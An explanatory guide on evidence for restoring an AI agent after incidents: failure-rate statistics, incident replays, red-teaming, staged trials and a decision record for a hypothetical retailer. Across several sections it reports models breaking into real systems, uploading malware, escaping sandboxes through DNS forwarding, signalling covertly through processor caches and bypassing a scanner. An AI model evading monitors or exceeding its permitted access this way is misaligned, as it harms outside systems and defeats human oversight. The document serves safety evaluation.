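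The later search of about 481 million transcripts also covered training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. It found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked. But a search with a 50% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The search therefore probably wasn't very poor, but four incidents are too few to tell whether it was good or mediocre. The retailer could test its own search by hiding 50 invented deletions in a copy of the log and counting how many the search finds.

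Records are also better evidence of what an agent did than of why. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards concluding that it was in a simulation, and that the company should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model said. In one test, researchers showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the result of each tool call from its incident, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of them.

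An operator who accepts the July account would close the internet connection and consider the problem solved. Closing it would probably have prevented these incidents, but the model would still tend to explain away evidence.

### How much a clean record proves

Many test runs without an incident can still be weak evidence that a repair worked. In Anthropic's first figures, three incidents in 141,000 runs give a rate of about one in 47,000. If the repair did nothing to change that rate and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no incident in 10,000 runs would still be (1 − 1/47,000)^10,000, or about 81%.

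The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. One of the three incidents consisted of four runs that attacked the same target, so six runs went wrong. Six in 141,000 is about one in 23,500, which lowers the chance of a clean result to about 65%. The choice of records matters even more. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but the rate fell mainly because Anthropic added records from activities where such an intrusion was less likely, not because the models had become safer.

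Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, n independent runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. This bound is the failure rate p at which n runs would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, p ≈ 3/n.

With 10,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the error rate is about one in 3,300. To show that the rate had fallen below one in 47,000, Anthropic would need about 141,000 clean runs, as many as its first search covered. If the retailer's agent makes 200 changes a day, a clean month gives 6,000 changes and a limit of one in 2,000, which still allows a wrong change every ten days.

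Even this may be too optimistic, because the 6,000 changes may not be independent. Suppose the agent makes them with 30 scripts, one each night, and a faulty script spoils every change it makes. The retailer has then tested only 30 scripts, and under the rule up to about 10% of the agent's scripts could be faulty. The rule also assumes that staff notice every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/n.

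The rule also assumes that the failure rate stays the same. If the vendor replaces the model, the 6,000 clean changes were made by a different agent. They may still be informative if the two models are similar, but the formula doesn't show how informative. The failure rate can also change when the agent's surroundings change. The retailer can infer little from a clean October about the week before Christmas, when many more customers may buy the same present twice in a day.

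### Replaying known incidents

A replay tests a control on a failure that has already happened, so nobody has to wait for a rare failure to recur. The simplest replay feeds the recorded actions to the new control and checks whether it would have stopped them. The Anthropic tools that blocked every case in the company's October report passed this kind of test.

Anthropic had also replayed its earlier intrusions, with more varied results. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in one of its coding products would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the most serious incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, so the monitors wrongly concluded that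 nobody was being harmed.

A tool that blocks every known example may recognise little else, because engineers usually know the examples when they build it. A tool that blocked everything would also get a perfect score, so the retailer needs to replay a few hundred ordinary tickets and count how many the tool stops. A recording can't show what the agent would have tried after the block, which matters because OpenAI's agents repeatedly looked for another route.

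Researchers can test whether a model would behave the same way again by restarting it from a point in the record of an earlier run and letting it continue. Anthropic did this with an internal research model that had broken into outside systems but stopped once it realised they were real. In most of the repeat runs, the model continued the attack. Its decision to stop in the original run may therefore have been luck, and someone who read only that record would have trusted the model too much.

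Restarting a run can also test a proposed control. In the Mythos 5 incident, researchers inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in the model's input, the model stopped 90% of the time. When three of the model's own turns followed the reminder, it stopped 40% of the time, and without a reminder it never stopped. These runs began in the middle of an attack, so the percentages don't apply to a support agent. But they do give the retailer a reason to test whether its agent follows an instruction late in a long task, as well as at the start.

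Anthropic also recreated the situation in a simulation and tested newer models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on a real system, or they might wrongly conclude that it was also a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. The comparison suggests an improvement but does not show how often the newer models would take such actions in real use.

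### Adversarial testing and OpenAI's restart

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or AI agents try to defeat the controls. This can reveal a weakness that would take years to appear in ordinary work. A failed attempt is stronger evidence that the controls work if the testers were skilled, had plenty of time, and had few limits on what they could try.

OpenAI had used this method before its restart in August. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it hardened and red-teamed its research environments, according to Help Net Security. It assessed workloads one at a time before resuming them, and held back its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones. This was far more careful than the restart on 7 July, when agents reached the internet again within about a day.

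It still didn't prevent another escape. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's report, an internal research model had to identify the author of a blog post from clues on 20 September. The search tool gave no useful results, and the model tried and failed to reach search engines directly. It then found that the environment's DNS resolver, which looks up network addresses for website names, forwarded queries outside the environment. The model used these queries to send questions to a public chatbot.

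OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person soon began to review it. The run should then have stopped automatically, but Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the model kept running for another two and a half hours before staff stopped it by hand. Because a shutdown can fail even when the alarm works, a return to service needs a test of the whole sequence, from a harmless trigger to a stopped process.

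News reports disagree about the date of the incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes a statement from OpenAI that dates the incident to 20 September and the restart to 1 October. The Tribune reports an 11-day pause, which fits only the 20 September date.

During the pause, OpenAI used teams of agents, running on its models with the strongest hacking skills, to look for weaknesses. The agents attacked isolated copies of the company's infrastructure and had access to code and configuration details. This access made the test more demanding than a normal training run, in which a model has to discover such details for itself.

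The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, lists escapes from virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks among the findings. In one case, agents exchanged messages by altering data in a processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, and timing how long the data took to load, as Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains.

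OpenAI patched software, tightened network limits, and added checks for models that try to collaborate. It blocked the September route at two independent layers and limited DNS queries to approved domains and record types. It also improved monitoring and shutdown systems. Outside reviewers had not verified some of the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

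One of the flaws, in the widely used data compression program Brotli, shows why an engineer should check what is actually installed. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew that it created a security hole, but they hadn't released a new version. The latest release therefore still had the flaw until they published an update after OpenAI's disclosure.

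In OpenAI's tests, the agents did reach the live internet, but OpenAI says they found no route that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". The case for restarting therefore depends partly on the monitors and on being able to shut the agents down, and the shutdown had failed eleven days earlier. OpenAI's improvements to the shutdown are probably as important to the case as the software patches.

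Most of the restrictions stayed in place after 1 October. OpenAI has not resumed training the research model that escaped. Other frontier models (the company's most advanced) train in an "offline world" of stored web pages and can communicate only with approved agents, although staff need some connections to run and monitor the experiments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still ruled out live internet access during this training. The company plans to wait until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that it hasn't described those improvements. Unless OpenAI publishes criteria for relaxing the restrictions, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether a later decision to do so is based on evidence.

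Red-teaming results also go out of date, because a more capable model may find a route that its predecessor missed. OpenAI has reserved computing power for continuous red-teaming and made this testing part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the restart, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any such training run continues. The company calls fully rigorous safety cases an aspiration. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company's guidelines also recommend testing every service a model could access, including the stored web pages, and keeping agents' records in storage that nobody can edit.

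The retailer can't assemble teams of hacking agents, but it could pay a security tester for two days. The tester should have access to everything the agent can see, including its scripts and passwords, and should try to achieve a specific goal, such as issuing a refund or sending a fictitious customer's data outside the company.

### A restricted trial

Some failures appear only when an agent does real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model trained for very long tasks that a small group inside the company had begun to use. The model failed in ways that tests before its release had missed, and OpenAI paused access. IT Brief UK reports that in one case the model openly stated that it was taking steps to bypass a scanner.

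Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from these failures and gave users more visibility and control. It added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it if the model seems to be trying to get around a boundary. It also changed the training after finding that the model retained instructions less reliably during long runs. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so it also needs close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. Starting with a small group probably helped, since fewer people depended on the model when OpenAI had to withdraw it.

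At the retailer, the agent could flag suspected duplicate orders for two weeks while staff decide what to do with each. Suppose it flags 300 orders and 12 turn out to be genuine repeat purchases. If the agent had been deleting orders itself, it would have deleted those 12. Instead, the retailer has measured a 4% error rate among flagged orders without losing any, which is more informative than finding no errors.

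Later the agent could start changing order statuses, perhaps for one warehouse. Before that, staff should practise restoring orders from the saved versions and time how long it takes. If they need four hours and the parcels leave after two, the changes can't be reversed in time. Emails to people outside the company can't be reversed, so during the trial a person should read each one before the agent sends it.

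A trial's main weakness is that the restrictions that make it safe also limit what it can show. Two weeks without outside email provide no evidence of how the agent would use it. Staff also tend to watch a trial closely, and may miss errors in the tenth week that they would have caught in the first. Each time the retailer removes a restriction, it should treat the wider access as a new trial. Most rare failures will not appear in any trial, so the permanent limits have to keep their damage tolerable.

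### A record of the decision

The evidence will never be complete, so the manager's decision should state what the retailer still doesn't know and which limits make that acceptable. A one-page record is enough. Here is one for the hypothetical retailer:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Approved work | Answer tickets; update order statuses and delivery addresses; flag suspected duplicates for staff |
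| Evidence | The old script fails to delete orders on a copy of the database; staff reviewed 300 flagged orders; a security tester spent two days on the container; staff stopped the agent and restored 20 orders in a drill |
| Remaining unknowns | Whether the container can reach the backup server; which reports use tables that the agent's scripts created; how the agent handles the Christmas rush |
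| Limits | Write access to two columns only; 50 changed orders an hour; a block on the backup server; a supervisor reads emails that the sequence rule holds |
| Owner | Head of customer support |
| Expiry date | 30 November; write access then ends automatically unless the owner renews it |
| Stop conditions | The agent reads the fictitious customer's record; it tries to reach the payment system; staff find two wrongly changed orders in a week; the monitor or the saved versions stop working |
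| Events that reopen the analysis | A new model, tool, credential, instruction or use |

Each unknown should be covered by a limit on what the agent can do or a date when its approval expires. The retailer doesn't know whether the container can reach the backup server, so an engineer blocks the connection until someone finds out. The retailer can't test the Christmas rush in October, so the approval expires before the rush begins. If an unknown could lead to a serious loss and neither safeguard covers it, the agent isn't ready to return to service.

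The owner needs enough authority to keep the agent off when other departments want it back. Staff or software should be able to tell without debate whether a stop condition has been met. People could disagree about what counts as "unsafe behaviour", but not about whether the fictitious customer's record has been read. The threshold of two wrong orders in a week is arbitrary, but the retailer chose it before anyone had a reason to defend the agent. Where possible, software should stop the agent as soon as a condition is met, and staff should test this automatic stop every month.

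### Changes that reopen the analysis

The record covers the agent that the retailer tested, so it stops applying when that agent changes in an important way. After a model change, the retailer should repeat the replays and the trial, because both measured the old model's behaviour. If it rents the model, it should ask the vendor for a fixed version or advance notice of changes, because otherwise it may not learn of them. When the agent gets a new tool or credential, the retailer should check again which accounts can affect which assets.

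Changes to the agent's instructions or uses are easier to overlook because nobody has to change the software. If a manager adds "offer unhappy customers a credit", the agent may start paying out money through a tool it rarely used before. If the wholesale department starts using the agent, the old definition of a duplicate becomes much more dangerous, because a wholesale buyer may order the same product several times a day.

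Reopening the analysis doesn't always mean repeating all of it. For a new greeting in the agent's emails, an engineer might need only ten minutes and a replay of 50 old tickets. But the engineer should look at the change before deciding to do less. Olsen's advice on screening forms applies here too, so the form could ask whether the instruction text differs from the approved version.

In two legal regimes, whether a change requires a new assessment depends on what the developer planned and assessed in advance. Under one of them, the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification." This is a change after the system has gone on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's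 intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that its provider determined and documented beforehand don't count as substantial modifications.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A support agent like the retailer's would probably not be high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants generally would be. High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date generally come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This could discourage some owners from making large retrofits, even useful ones.

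The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes according to the plan without a new application. A significant change outside the plan normally requires one. Congress gave the FDA the power to authorise these plans in December 2022, and the agency issued its final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024.

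The retailer could add a short plan of this kind to its record. For example, the plan could let staff add an article to the agent's help files without reopening the analysis if a scan finds no passwords in the article and the agent still answers 50 test tickets correctly. An article that fails either check would go to the owner. The plan should not cover a new model in advance, because the retailer can't describe what that model will be able to do.
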